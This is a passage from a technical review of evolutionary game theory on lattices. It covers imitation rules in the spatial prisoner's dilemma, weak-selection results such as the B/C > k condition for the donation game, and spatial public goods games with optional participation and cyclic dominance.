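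So noisy copying sustains cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only where the temptation and the risk are both small. Doebeli and Hauert, who argue that the grid helps cooperation, also call this region rather small. Even copying the best neighbour does not sustain cooperation at the payoffs traditionally used in experiments and textbooks, which are 5 for a defector against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for a cooperator against a defector. On the usual scale these are b = 2 and S = −0.5, so b − S is 2.5. Hauert made the same observation in 2002.

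### A little imperfect copying

Best-neighbour copying requires each player to know all its neighbours' payoffs and never make a mistake. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation*, tested whether cooperation declines steadily as players become less accurate. At each update in their model, a player uses proportional copying with probability ρ and best-neighbour copying otherwise.

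In a prisoner's dilemma with b = 1.1 and S = −0.7 on an eight-neighbour grid, everyone defected under either pure rule, but almost everyone cooperated over a wide range of intermediate values of ρ.

With these payoffs, a cooperator on a straight border earns 2.9 and the defector opposite earns 3.3. Under best-neighbour copying alone, the border is frozen. The defectors don't see anyone who earns more than they do, and the cooperators see others behind them who earn 8. Proportional copying can set the border in motion:

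1. A cooperator on the border picks a defector opposite, which earned 0.4 more, and copies it. This happens rarely.
2. The new defector leaves a hole in the row of cooperators. Defectors facing the hole have lost a cooperating neighbour and now earn 2.2 instead of 3.3.
3. One of them also touches a cooperator that still earns 2.9. If it uses proportional copying, it may switch.
4. The next defector along the border now has four cooperating neighbours and earns 4.4. But it touches a cooperator that has six and earns 4.6. Under best-neighbour copying it switches at once, which creates the same situation for the defector after it, and so on along the whole row.

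Proportional copying slowly creates irregularities, and best-neighbour copying quickly turns them into an advance. This second step requires 6 + 2S > 4b, or 2b − S < 3. When ρ is small but not zero, this condition replaces b − S < 5/3. The change adds games where cooperating is risky and the temptation is slight, such as this one, and removes others, since at S = 0 the limit on b falls from 5/3 to 3/2.

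The first two changes depend on proportional copying, so the border starts to move at a rate proportional to ρ². With very small ρ the population still reaches cooperation, but it takes a very long time. Other rules can replace proportional copying, including one in which a player copies a random neighbour regardless of payoffs, provided that players use it rarely. Averaged over all prisoner's dilemma games, cooperation peaked at an intermediate ρ when players updated simultaneously, and stayed high over a broad range of ρ when they updated one at a time. Players therefore don't always have to copy their best neighbour to sustain cooperation, but they must do so often enough for rows to advance faster than irregularities accumulate.

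## The donation game when payoffs matter only slightly

Most of the thresholds so far come from simulations. Mathematicians can calculate the outcome exactly in one limiting case, where the game is a simple kind of prisoner's dilemma and payoffs barely affect who copies whom.

In the donation game, a cooperator pays a cost C for each neighbour to receive a benefit B, which is larger than C. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. Two cooperators therefore earn B − C each and two defectors earn 0. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns −C and the defector earns B. (Most papers write b and c for the benefit and the cost, but b already stands for the temptation here.)

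Dividing these payoffs by B − C gives b = B/(B − C) and S = −C/(B − C), so b and S add up to 1. For B = 5 and C = 1, b is 1.25 and S is −0.25. Fu, Nowak and Hauert simulated the same family of prisoner's dilemmas with proportional copying.

### Weak selection

In these models a player's fitness is 1 − w + w × payoff, where w, a number between 0 and 1, is the intensity of selection. If w is 1, fitness equals payoff, and if w is close to 0, all players have nearly the same fitness, which biologists call weak selection. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, justify this case by pointing out that the game is only one of many things that affect an individual's fitness.

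Under the Fermi rule, w is 1/K, so weak selection means large copying noise. Best-neighbour and proportional copying have no weak-selection limit, because the scale of the payoffs doesn't matter under those rules.

At w = 0 the game is the voter model, and on a finite grid one strategy eventually takes over by chance. Each of the N players is equally likely to be the one whose initial strategy spreads to everyone, so a single cooperator among defectors takes over with probability 1/N. Selection favours cooperators if it raises this probability above 1/N. Earlier sections instead measured the share of cooperators in a long-lasting mixture.

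This case is solvable because the payoffs hardly influence where the cooperators are. In the other models, payoffs depend on the clusters and also reshape them. Here one can first work out how the strategies cluster under random copying, then average the payoffs over that arrangement. *Evolutionary dynamics on graphs* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2009) describes the result as a first-order correction to neutral evolution.

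When selection isn't weak, no such shortcut exists for networks in general. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) states that predicting the outcome is then PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists expect the problem to have no fast general solution. This result is about networks in general, so it doesn't rule out a formula for the square grid.

### Why the benefit must exceed k times the cost

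The best-known result uses death-birth updating. A randomly chosen player dies, and a neighbour, chosen with probability proportional to fitness, fills the empty cell with a copy of itself. Among people, this means that a player copies a neighbour's strategy without considering how well its own was doing. If one of the four neighbours cooperates, a cooperator fills the cell with a probability very close to 1/4. Payoffs shift this probability slightly up or down.

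Ohtsuki and colleagues found that selection favours cooperators on a large network where everyone has k neighbours if

B/C > k

The argument starts with how strategies cluster when players copy at random. Let q_C be the share of cooperators among a cooperator's neighbours, and q_D the share of cooperators among a defector's neighbours.

When a defector's cell goes to a cooperator, the neighbour that filled it certainly cooperates. Each of the other k − 1 neighbours cooperates with probability q_D. The grid therefore gains 1 + (k − 1)q_D pairs of neighbouring cooperators on average. When a cooperator's cell goes to a defector, the neighbour that filled it defects, and the grid loses (k − 1)q_C such pairs. Under random copying the two kinds of change are equally common, so clustering settles when

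(k − 1)q_C = 1 + (k − 1)q_D

If one neighbour is left out of the count, a cooperator thus has on average exactly one more cooperating neighbour than a defector. If 10% of players on a four-neighbour grid cooperate, q_C is 0.4 and q_D is 0.067. Among three neighbours, a cooperator then has on average 1.2 cooperators and a defector has 0.2.

Now suppose a player dies, and a cooperator and a defector next to it compete for the cell. Both got the same benefit from the dead player, so that benefit cancels out. From its other neighbours, the cooperator collects one benefit more than the defector, but it also pays the cost k times. In the example, the cooperator earns 1.2B − 4C and the defector earns 0.2B. The difference is B − kC whatever the overall share of cooperators, so the condition holds from a single cooperator to a full grid.

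Ohtsuki and colleagues compared the rule with one by the biologist William Hamilton, under which animals should help relatives if B/C exceeds 1/r, where r measures how closely they are related. On a network, 1/k takes the place of r. They also suggested testing the network rule on people, which experimenters later did.

The derivation uses the pair approximation, which ignores loops, and assumes a very large population. Ohtsuki and colleagues therefore checked it by running a million simulations for each case on grids and other networks of 100 and 500 players, at w = 0.01. Cooperators needed a ratio somewhat above k, and the gap was smaller in the larger populations.

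### The exact condition on a finite grid

Taylor, Day and Wild (2007), in *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph*, derived the exact condition for N players:

B/C > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2)

The proof requires that, for any two players, some symmetry of the network swaps them. The grid on a torus meets this condition because a half turn about the point midway between two cells swaps them. For 100 by 100 cells with four neighbours each, the threshold is 9,998/2,498, or about 4.002.

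| Grid | Four neighbours | Eight neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 | 5.41 | 20.4 |
| 10 by 10 | 4.26 | 9.33 |
| 100 by 100 | 4.002 | 8.011 |

If k is at least half of N, as on a 4 by 4 torus with eight neighbours, selection never favours cooperators in this game.

One can also derive the formula with coalescing random walks, a method that *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) applies to all networks. Under random copying, a player got its strategy from a neighbour, which got it from one of its own neighbours, and so on. Traced back in time, this ancestry is a random walk across the grid. Two players whose walks meet have a common ancestor and therefore the same strategy.

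Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average times two walkers take to meet if they start at the two ends of a random walk of one, two or three steps. One of the two walkers moves in each unit of time. The longer they take to meet, the more often the players at their starting sites have different strategies.

Two players competing for an empty cell are two steps apart, so a cooperator pays more than its competitor in proportion to t₂. Its neighbours are one step away from it, while its competitor's neighbours are three steps away. Its extra benefit is therefore proportional to t₃ − t₁. Selection favours cooperators if

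B(t₃ − t₁) > C t₂

On a grid, the three times follow from the fact that two walkers starting in the same cell meet again after N moves on average.

1. After the first of these moves the walkers are neighbours, so t₁ = N − 1.
2. Another move puts them at the ends of a two-step walk. They can't have been in the same cell before it, so t₂ = t₁ − 1 = N − 2.
3. The ends of a two-step walk are the same cell with probability 1/k. Those cases count as 0 in t₂, although the walkers would need N moves to meet again. Allowing for this, one more move gives t₃ = t₂ − 1 + N/k = N − 3 + N/k.

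So t₃ − t₁ is N/k − 2, which gives the exact condition. Triangles don't affect this calculation, because a walker needs three steps to go round one. The eight-neighbour grid therefore has the same threshold as a random network of the same size in which everyone has eight neighbours. Triangles did make a large difference in the simulations by Roca and colleagues, where payoffs mattered much more.

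The same times give the probability that a single cooperator takes over. *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* restates the formula by Allen and colleagues, in which payoffs are averages over the neighbours and δ is the intensity of selection:

probability ≈ 1/N + (δ/2N)[B(t₃ − t₁) − C t₂]

On a 10 by 10 grid with B = 5, C = 1 and δ = 0.01, a single cooperator has about a 1.09% chance of taking over the grid, compared with 1% under random copying. Although selection favours cooperators here, they still disappear in almost 99% of runs.

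For other starts, with n cooperators among N players, cooperation takes over with probability n/N under random copying. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* shows that whether weak selection raises this probability depends on where the cooperators are, through a few averages that one can calculate from the starting grid.

### What the random-walk methods add

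The method of Allen and colleagues also works when players have different numbers of neighbours or some links count more than others. They found that strong links between pairs help cooperation most. Suppose each player on a large four-neighbour grid has one partner among its neighbours, and plays and copies that partner three times as often as each of the others. Their formula gives a threshold of 36/12 = 3 instead of 4. As the link between partners gets stronger, the threshold approaches 1. A star, in which everyone is linked only to one central player, never favours cooperation, but linking the centres of two large stars gives a threshold of 5/2.

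The probabilists Ted Cox, Richard Durrett and Edwin Perkins studied infinite lattices with what they call voter model perturbations. Players copy random neighbours, apart from a small bias that depends on the strategies nearby. They proved that, seen from far enough away and over long enough times, the local share u of a strategy follows a smooth equation:

∂u/∂t = (σ²/2)∇²u + f(u)

The first term describes how random copying spreads the strategies, with σ² measuring how far a copy travels. The second, f(u), gives the effect of the bias, averaged over the arrangement that random copying produces. Durrett later showed that for games f(u) has the form of a replicator equation with altered payoffs, which depend on the chances that random walks meet. The full equation can show whether two strategies coexist and which way a border between them moves, which a takeover probability can't.

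Their theorem needs a lattice with at least three dimensions, so it doesn't cover the square grid. In two dimensions, two random walkers always meet eventually, so under random copying, single-strategy regions keep growing and no stable local mixture remains to average over.

### Why comparing with one neighbour never helps

When K is large, the copying probability under the Fermi rule is about 1/2 + (neighbour's payoff − own payoff)/(4K), so only the average payoff gap between neighbouring cooperators and defectors matters.

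The cooperator's opponent defects, so the cooperator has (k − 1)q_C cooperating neighbours on average. The defector's opponent cooperates, so the defector has (k − 1)q_D + 1. By the clustering equation, these totals are equal. In the example with 10% cooperators, both players have an average of 1.2 cooperating neighbours. The cooperator earns 1.2B − 4C and the defector earns 1.2B, so the defector is ahead by 4C however large the benefit is.

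Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, show that this rule gives the same equation as birth-death updating, in which a player chosen in proportion to fitness replaces a random neighbour with a copy of itself. An exact calculation by Taylor and colleagues shows that the advantage of cooperating under birth-death updating is proportional to −B − C(N − 1), which is negative for every positive benefit and cost and doesn't depend on the network.

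The result depends on whether neighbours of the same cell compete on the basis of their payoffs. Allen, Lippner and Nowak found that the results for the two update orders swap if payoffs affect who dies instead of who reproduces. Choosing the dying player by payoff and filling its cell at random does not help cooperators. Choosing the reproducing player at random and letting payoffs decide which neighbour it displaces gives the same condition for cooperation as death-birth updating.

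Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues find this troubling because births and deaths in nature don't follow a strict order. In *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations* (2013), they propose a mixture of the two processes. Ohtsuki and Nowak's rates give the threshold for such a mixture. If a fraction m of the updates are death-birth, the average advantage of cooperators is proportional to mB − kC, so they need B/C > k/m. With equal parts of both on a four-neighbour grid, the threshold is 8. A large enough benefit favours cooperators unless all updates are birth-death.

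### Correcting the payoffs for the network

Ohtsuki and Nowak extended the pair approximation to all games. They found that, under weak selection, a game on a network where each player has k neighbours behaves like a game with different payoffs in a well-mixed population. On the usual scale, S becomes S + H and b becomes b − H, where H is a correction. Payoffs between players with the same strategy don't change.

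| Copying rule | Correction H | Cooperators win the donation game if | b and S after correction, for B/C = 5 and k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | (k + 1 + S − b)/((k + 1)(k − 2)) | B/C > k | 0.90 and 0.10 |
| Moran rule | (k + 3 + 3S − 3b)/((k + 3)(k − 2)) | B/C > k + 2 | 1.07 and −0.07 |
| Fermi rule with large K, or birth-death | (1 + S − b)/(k − 2) | never | 1.50 and −0.50 |

Before the correction, b is 1.25 and S is −0.25. Death-birth updating turns this prisoner's dilemma into a harmony game. Under the Moran rule, which Ohtsuki and Nowak call imitation updating, it barely remains a prisoner's dilemma. This rule also counts the updating player's own fitness, which helps defectors at a border because they earn more than cooperators there and so are less likely to switch. Under the Fermi rule, the dilemma is harsher than in a well-mixed population.

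The correction can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a different game. In an example from Ohtsuki and Nowak, mutual cooperation pays 5 and mutual defection pays 1, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 8 and the cooperator gets 0. On the usual scale, b is 1.75 and S is −0.25. With three neighbours and death-birth updating, H is 0.5, so b becomes 1.25 and S becomes 0.25. This is a snowdrift game, in which half the players cooperate. With four neighbours, H is only 0.3 and the share of cooperators falls to 10%.

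Beyond the donation game, these corrections are approximations, because the pair approximation treats the network as if it had no loops. Allen, Lippner and Nowak proved an exact condition, valid for any payoffs, for a single cooperator to be more likely to take over than a single defector. On a large grid with death-birth updating, the condition is b − S < (k + 1)/(k − 1), where the right-hand side is 5/3 with four neighbours and 9/7 with eight.

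### When payoffs matter more

The results remain accurate when selection is weak but noticeable. Allen and colleagues simulated networks of 100 players in which cooperating reduced fitness by 2.5%, the reduction biologists measured for a cooperative behaviour in yeast, and their threshold closely matched the simulations. Taylor's group found that simulations with a cost of 0.1 agreed with the exact formula on networks of 6 to 20 players with three neighbours each.

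Stronger selection can change the results greatly. Fu, Wang and colleagues studied networks of 100 players who had four neighbours on average, with a few having many. They used death-birth updating with B/C = 2 and occasional random changes of strategy. Cooperators made up 49.5% of the population on average at w = 0.001 and 12.3% at w = 0.999. Defectors had the advantage in both cases, as the rule predicts when B/C is below four, but the advantage was large only under strong selection.

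When a rule compares a player with its neighbours, the strength of selection can even change whether the grid helps cooperators. Under weak selection, the Fermi rule never favours cooperators in the donation game. But Fu, Nowak and Hauert found that on an eight-neighbour grid with proportional copying, cooperators survive up to about b = 1.18, or a B/C of at least about 6.5. Under best-neighbour copying, a straight border moves in the cooperators' favour if 5B − 8C is above 3B, which requires a B/C above 4. Both values are below 8, the threshold for death-birth updating with eight neighbours. Under strong selection, successful clusters shape the grid, and the weak-selection calculation leaves this out.

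The reversal is even clearer in the stag hunt with b = 0.65 and S = −0.65. With eight neighbours, the Fermi correction is −0.3/6 = −0.05. This raises the share of cooperators needed for everyone to end up cooperating from 65% to 70%, so the grid should slightly harm cooperation. Roca and colleagues showed that with proportional copying, the grid instead led to full cooperation when half the players started as cooperators.

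In the snowdrift game with S = 2 − b, the weak-selection prediction is closer to the simulations. For eight neighbours, the Fermi correction predicts that everyone cooperates below b = 1.125 and nobody does above b = 1.875. In the simulations by Fu, Nowak and Hauert, which use proportional copying, these limits are about 1.1 and 1.78. The agreement is worse between the limits, where the correction predicts that the grid helps cooperators up to b = 1.5 and harms them above it, while in the simulations the harm begins near 1.1.

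## The public goods game, with and without the option of staying out

In a public goods game, a whole group shares one pot. Each cooperator pays 1 into the pot and each defector pays nothing. The total grows by a factor r, and every member then receives an equal share, whether or not they paid. If n of the G members cooperate, then

a cooperator earns rn/G − 1, and a defector earns rn/G.

A player's share doesn't depend on effort here, as it does in the involution game of the next section.

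*Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) describes a typical laboratory version. An experimenter gives six people a dollar each, triples whatever they put into the pot, and splits it equally among all six. If everyone pays in, each ends up with three dollars. But a dollar in the pot returns only 50 cents to the person who paid it, so each person does better by keeping theirs. The same conflict between individual and group interest arises whenever r is between 1 and G.

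One group is equivalent to a set of pairwise games. Hauert and Szabó (2003), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods Games in Different Geometries*, show that the payoffs are the same as if every member played the donation game with every other, with

B = r/G and C = (G − r)/(G(G − 1)).

In a group of five with r = 4, the benefit is 0.8 and the cost is 0.05. The cost reaches 0 at r = 5.

### Random groups

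In a well-mixed population, each player meets four random partners, of whom a share x cooperate on average. A cooperator earns r(1 + 4x)/5 − 1 and a defector earns 4rx/5. The difference is r/5 − 1, so cooperating earns more only if r is above 5, however many others cooperate. When Flores and colleagues simulated groups that formed at random in every step, either everyone defected or everyone cooperated, with the change between the two outcomes at r = G.

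This assumes that players compare themselves with someone from a different group. Within a group, a defector always earns 1 more than a cooperator, even if r is above 5. If a cooperator and a defector who compare payoffs always belong to each other's groups, both groups contain 1 + 3x cooperators on average, and the cooperator earns 1 less at every r. *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game* uses this version, in which cooperators always die out in a well-mixed population. Most papers use the threshold r = 5 for comparison.

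### One player's payoff on the grid

On the four-neighbour grid, each player belongs to five overlapping groups of five, one centred on the player and one on each neighbour. A cooperator contributes 1 to each group's pot, or 5 in total.

Suppose that r = 4 and that cooperators fill the upper half of the grid and defectors the lower half. A cooperator just above the front then earns:

| Group centred on | Cooperators in the group | Cooperator's payoff |
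|---|---|---|
| the player itself | 4 | 2.2 |
| the cooperator above | 5 | 3.0 |
| the cooperator to the left | 4 | 2.2 |
| the cooperator to the right | 4 | 2.2 |
| the defector below | 1 | −0.2 |
| Total | 18 | 9.4 |

The defector below the front finds 1, 4, 1, 1 and 0 cooperators in its five groups. It earns 7 × 0.8 = 5.6.

Flores and colleagues simplify the sum by counting how many groups each cell shares with the player. The player itself counts five times, its four neighbours and the four cells diagonal to it count twice each, and the four cells two steps away in a straight line count once each. If W is the total of these counts over the cooperators, a cooperator earns rW/5 − 5 and a defector earns rW/5. On the straight front, W is 18 for the cooperator and 7 for the defector, so the cooperator earns more if 11r/5 > 5, or r > 2.27.

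Some studies simplify the game by counting only the group centred on the player. The cooperator on the front then earns 2.2 and the defector 0.8. This version is exactly the donation game with four neighbours.

### When cooperators survive and when they take over

The most widely used thresholds are for the Fermi rule at K = 0.5, with payoffs summed over all five groups. *Reward and cooperation in the spatial public goods game* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2010) reports that cooperators survive above r = 3.74 and eliminate defectors above r = 5.49. *Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games* (2012) gives the lower threshold more precisely as 3.748. The review *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) describes both transitions as continuous and uses 3.74 to separate harsh from lenient conditions for cooperation.

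Compared with random groups, the grid helps cooperators when r is between 3.74 and 5 but helps defectors between 5 and 5.49. A lone defector among cooperators earns 4r, while each of its neighbours earns 4.6r − 5. At r = 5.2 these payoffs are 20.8 and 18.9, so a neighbour can still copy the defector.

The thresholds change with the copying rule and with the groups that players count.

| Payoffs on the four-neighbour grid | Copying rule | Cooperators survive above | Cooperators take over above |
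|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over five groups | Fermi, K = 0.5 | r = 3.74 | r = 5.49 |
| One group | Fermi, K = 0.1, small cost of switching | r = 4.526 | |
| Average since the last change of strategy | proportional copying | r = 2.4 | r = 3.1 |

The second row comes from Szabó and Hauert, in *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*. Summing over five groups makes payoff differences roughly five times as large, so K = 0.5 with five groups is comparable to K = 0.1 with one. At similar noise, cooperators can survive at a lower r when payoffs are summed over all five groups. The last row comes from Hauert and Szabó. Their players never copy a neighbour who earned less, and each average payoff includes games in the neighbours' groups.

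Whether larger groups make cooperation harder or easier depends on the measure. Hauert and Szabó found that cooperators need a multiplier r above 2.4 in groups of five, 2.75 in groups of seven and 3.265 in groups of nine, and concluded that cooperation is harder to establish in larger groups. Flores and colleagues divide r by the group size, which gives what a cooperator gets back from each unit it contributes, and conclude that more neighbours help cooperation on two-dimensional grids. Hauert and Szabó's results also fit this conclusion, because on that scale their thresholds fall as groups grow, from 0.48 to 0.39 to 0.36.

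### Why low noise helps here

In the pairwise game on this grid, cooperators do best at a moderate noise level K and die out as K goes to 0. *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games* (Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó, 2009) compares pairwise games with groups of five, adjusting K to the group size. In groups of five, the r that cooperators need instead falls steadily as K goes to 0.

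They attribute the difference to shared groups, which link players who are not neighbours. For example, suppose one defector on the straight front at r = 4 becomes a cooperator. The defector beside it now has a second cooperating neighbour and earns more. Whether it also switches depends on how much less it still earns than the cooperator directly above it.

| | Defector earns | Cooperator above it earns | Gap |
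|---|---|---|---|
| One group, before the newcomer switches | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| One group, after | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Five groups, before | 5.6 | 9.4 | 3.8 |
| Five groups, after | 7.2 | 11.0 | 3.8 |

With one group, the cooperator above gains nothing from the newcomer, because their cells touch only at a corner. With five groups, they share two pots, so the cooperator and the defector each gain 1.6 and the gap between them stays the same. Like the overlapping triangles of the kagome lattice in the pairwise game, the shared pots let a newcomer raise the payoff of a cooperator that its defecting neighbours can copy.

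Results on other networks support this explanation. Szolnoki and colleagues found the same change on the honeycomb lattice, where each player has three neighbours, and on random networks where each player has four, both of which have few triangles. On the triangular lattice, which has many triangles, low noise was already best for cooperators in pairwise games, and larger groups only shifted the thresholds.

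Cooperation depends on players belonging to several groups, not on group size. In the study by Flores and colleagues, the cooperators who died out on the four-neighbour grid at K = 0.001 counted only their own group of five. When players counted all five of their groups, cooperators made up about 54% of the grid at r = 4 and the same noise.

That result still depended on how many players cooperated at first. When only 10% did, cooperators died out on the four-neighbour grid but could survive on the kagome lattice. Flores and colleagues explain that cooperation on the four-neighbour grid grows only from fairly large clusters, which are rare when a few cooperators are placed at random.

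### What the master equations predict

*Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game* models random networks in which each player has four neighbours and counts only the payoff from its own group. Its equations track ten variables over time, the shares of cooperators and of defectors with zero, one, two, three or four cooperating neighbours. The study compares the results with simulations of 100,000 players over 5,000 steps.

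The equations agree well with the simulations at both ends of the noise range. At K = 0, a cooperator with m cooperating neighbours earns more than a defector with n if m + 1 − n is above 5/r. Since m + 1 − n is a whole number, the outcome can change only when 5/r passes a whole number. In both the equations and the simulations, cooperators die out below r = 2.5 and coexist with defectors above it, and their share jumps at r = 5. At very high noise, the two strategies cannot coexist, and the boundary between them is at r = 5 in both. The equations also show that cooperators cannot survive below r = 5/3 at any noise level, because even the best-placed cooperator then earns less than the worst-placed defector next to it.

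The equations do worse at low noise near r = 4, where the simulations show a sharp boundary between survival and extinction that the equations do not reproduce. The study attributes this mismatch to the limited size of the simulated networks and the limited accuracy of the equations, which ignore loops.

The equations also fail to predict that defectors disappear at zero noise when r is above 5. Only gangs of one or two defectors are left in that range, and they wander and merge like the gangs near the lower threshold of the pairwise game. In the simulations, the share of defectors fell in inverse proportion to time until one gang was left. The equations describe an infinite network without loops, where gangs may never meet, so defectors persist.

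The zero-noise result between r = 2.5 and r = 5 is hard to reconcile with earlier work. In this range, a cooperator earns more than a neighbouring defector exactly when it has more cooperating neighbours than the defector does. The same is true in the pairwise game with S = 0 and b between 1 and 4/3. For those values, Vukov and colleagues concluded that cooperation disappears on random four-neighbour networks as the noise goes to 0. Runs of 5,000 steps may be too short to show a decline in cooperation.

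### A third strategy: staying out

Hauert, De Monte and colleagues made participation optional by adding loners, who stay out of the game and receive a small fixed income σ. The participants share the pot, and a participant who finds no partner also receives σ. This income is above the 0 that each player earns in a group of defectors and below the r − 1 that each earns in a group of cooperators.

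Each strategy now does well against one of the others and badly against the remaining one, as in rock-paper-scissors:

- **Defectors beat cooperators.** They receive the same share and pay nothing.
- **Loners beat defectors.** When few players contribute, the pots are almost empty, and σ is more than a defector gets.
- **Cooperators beat loners.** When most players stay out, two or three cooperators can share a pot and earn r − 1 each.

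The last step needs an explanation, because a defector in such a small group still earns 1 more than the cooperators in it. With S participants, a player gets back r/S of each unit it contributes. If r is 3 and only two players take part, a cooperator gets back 1.5 for each unit, so contributing raises its own payoff.

Cooperators can then earn more on average even though defectors earn more in every group, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Hauert and colleagues give an example with two groups of ten and r = 5. In a group with eight cooperators and two defectors, the cooperators earn 3 and the defectors 4. In a group with two cooperators and eight defectors, the cooperators earn 0 and the defectors 1. Over both groups, cooperators average 2.4 and defectors 1.6, because most cooperators are in the richer group.

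The return to cooperation needs at least two cooperators to start. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) points out that a single cooperator among loners finds no partner and earns σ like everyone else, so it is as likely to disappear as to be copied. Once there are two cooperators, they have the advantage.

In a well-mixed population that follows the replicator equation, the shares of the three strategies cycle. If r is above 2, they cycle around a mixed equilibrium, which the payoff formulas place at about 46% loners, 27% cooperators and 27% defectors for groups of five with r = 3 and σ = 1. If r is 2 or less, a cooperator gets back no more from its own contribution than it put in, even in a group of two, and most of the population are loners, with short bursts of cooperation.

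Averaged over time, each strategy earns exactly σ, which everyone would receive without the game, so voluntary participation doesn't make players richer. Hauert and colleagues therefore compare the game to the land of the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's story, where one has to run to stay in the same place.

### Travelling fronts

Szabó and Hauert put the three strategies on a four-neighbour grid, with one group per player, σ = 1 and the Fermi rule at K = 0.1. They also subtracted a switching cost of 0.1 from a better-earning neighbour's advantage. Without loners, cooperators survived only when r was above 4.526. With loners, all three strategies coexisted from r = 2 up to 4.6005. Below r = 2, only loners survived, because even a group of cooperators earns less than a loner. Above 4.6005, the loners died out, and the game became the same as if everyone had to take part.

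Cooperators at the border of a loner region earn r − 1, which is more than the loners' σ, so they spread into it. On another side of the same cluster, defectors exploit the cooperators and replace them. Loners then take over the defectors' region, where nobody contributes, and cooperators can return. This cycle produces waves that travel across the grid.

In any one cell the three strategies replace each other in turn, but across a large grid their shares stay nearly constant. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014) contrasts this with the oscillations of the well-mixed population. On the grid, different places are at different stages of the cycle, so local rises and falls in each share cancel out.

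According to Hauert and Szabó, loners protect cooperators by occupying cells at the edge of a cluster where defectors would otherwise be, and by making the groups smaller. Suppose r = 3 and a cooperator has one cooperating and one defecting neighbour. If its other two neighbours are defectors, five players share the pot and the cooperator earns 2 × 3/5 − 1 = 0.2. If they are loners, three players share it and the cooperator earns 2 × 3/3 − 1 = 1.

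Loners lower the threshold for cooperators under other rules as well. The second, third and fourth rows of the table use proportional copying.

| Model | σ | Cooperators survive without loners above | Cooperators survive with loners above | Loners die out above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four neighbours, Fermi rule | 1 | r = 4.526 | r = 2 | r = 4.60 |
| Four neighbours, average payoffs | 0.8 | r = 2.4 | r = 1.8 | r = 2.7 |
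| Eight neighbours, average payoffs | 0.8 | r = 3.265 | r = 2.03 | r = 3.7 |
| Eight neighbours, all nine groups | 1 | r = 3.90 | r = 2 | r = 4.17 |

The last row is from Hauert and colleagues, and the two rows above it are from Hauert and Szabó. The thresholds with and without loners differ more in groups of nine than in groups of five, so loners seem to matter more in large groups.

The option of staying out keeps both cooperators and defectors alive at low r, but it does not necessarily benefit the population. On the eight-neighbour grid, Hauert and colleagues found that the average payoff at low r was below σ, so the population would have earned more if nobody could play the game.

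On a grid, voluntary participation can sustain cooperation even when players interact in pairs. Szabó and Fáth report that in a prisoner's dilemma with loners on the four-neighbour grid, cooperators survive at any temptation b. Without loners, cooperators die out on this grid above b = 1.078. In a well-mixed population, by contrast, Hauert and Szabó report that a two-player public goods game with r below 2 always ends with only loners.

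Just above r = 2, the cycle depends on very few defectors. Szabó and Hauert found that they form small islands and become rarer as r approaches 2, while the shares of cooperators and loners become equal. If the last defectors die out by chance, nothing stops cooperators from replacing the loners and taking over the whole grid. The typical size of the regions is proportional to 1/(r − 2), so it doubles when the distance to the threshold halves. Simulations in this range need very large grids and a careful start, such as lowering r gradually.

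At the other end of the range, the loners' share falls to zero with an exponent of 0.58, the value for directed percolation. In the game without loners, the cooperators' share falls to zero similarly, with a measured exponent of 0.55. Both transitions belong to the directed percolation class, even though loners leave behind a changing mixture of cooperators and defectors, while cooperators leave behind only defectors.

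In *Volunteering in Public Goods games*, Hauert (2005) simulated players with eight neighbours who play in random groups of five, with σ = 1 and proportional copying. Loners died out at r = 3.01 and defectors at r = 3.68. Just above r = 3.68, the last defectors typically took 20,000 to 30,000 generations to disappear.

### Other cycles

Instead of players who stay out, Szolnoki and Perc added a third strategy, cooperators who also pay to reward the other cooperators in their groups. Ordinary cooperators do better than these rewarders because they receive the rewards without paying for any. Defectors do better than ordinary cooperators, and rewarders do better than defectors if the rewards are large enough.

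Because of this cycle, changes that help cooperators can also help defectors. At r = 2 and a low cost of rewarding, moderate rewards eliminated the defectors. Once the reward rose above 0.775, ordinary cooperators could also survive, and defectors returned by exploiting them. The defectors disappeared again when the reward reached about 0.873. Raising r to 3.5 also led to more defectors, up to 19% of the grid, because a larger r supports the cooperators they exploit.

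Bacteria can form a similar cycle. *Spatial structure*, a review of microbial communities, cites a 2002 study by Kerr and colleagues of three strains of *Escherichia coli*. One strain produces a toxin that kills the sensitive strain. The sensitive strain outgrows the resistant strain, because resistance slows growth, and the resistant strain outgrows the toxin producer, because making the toxin slows growth further. On plates, where each day's transfer to a fresh plate preserved the spatial pattern, all three strains remained common for the week, about 66 generations. In a shaken flask, only the resistant strain remained at detectable levels. The same happened on plates where the researchers scrambled the pattern at each transfer, so mixing made the difference, not growth on a surface. The strains spread by growing and killing, and no cell copied a more successful neighbour. Mixing was also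 more destructive than in the public goods game, where the replicator equation keeps all three strategies in circulation without a grid if r is above 2.

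## The involution game: competing for shares of a fixed resource

In the involution game, players spend effort to win a larger share of a pot whose size is fixed, whereas cooperators in a public goods game make the pot larger for everyone. One player's extra effort therefore leaves less for the rest of the group, so researchers call low-effort players cooperators and high-effort players defectors.

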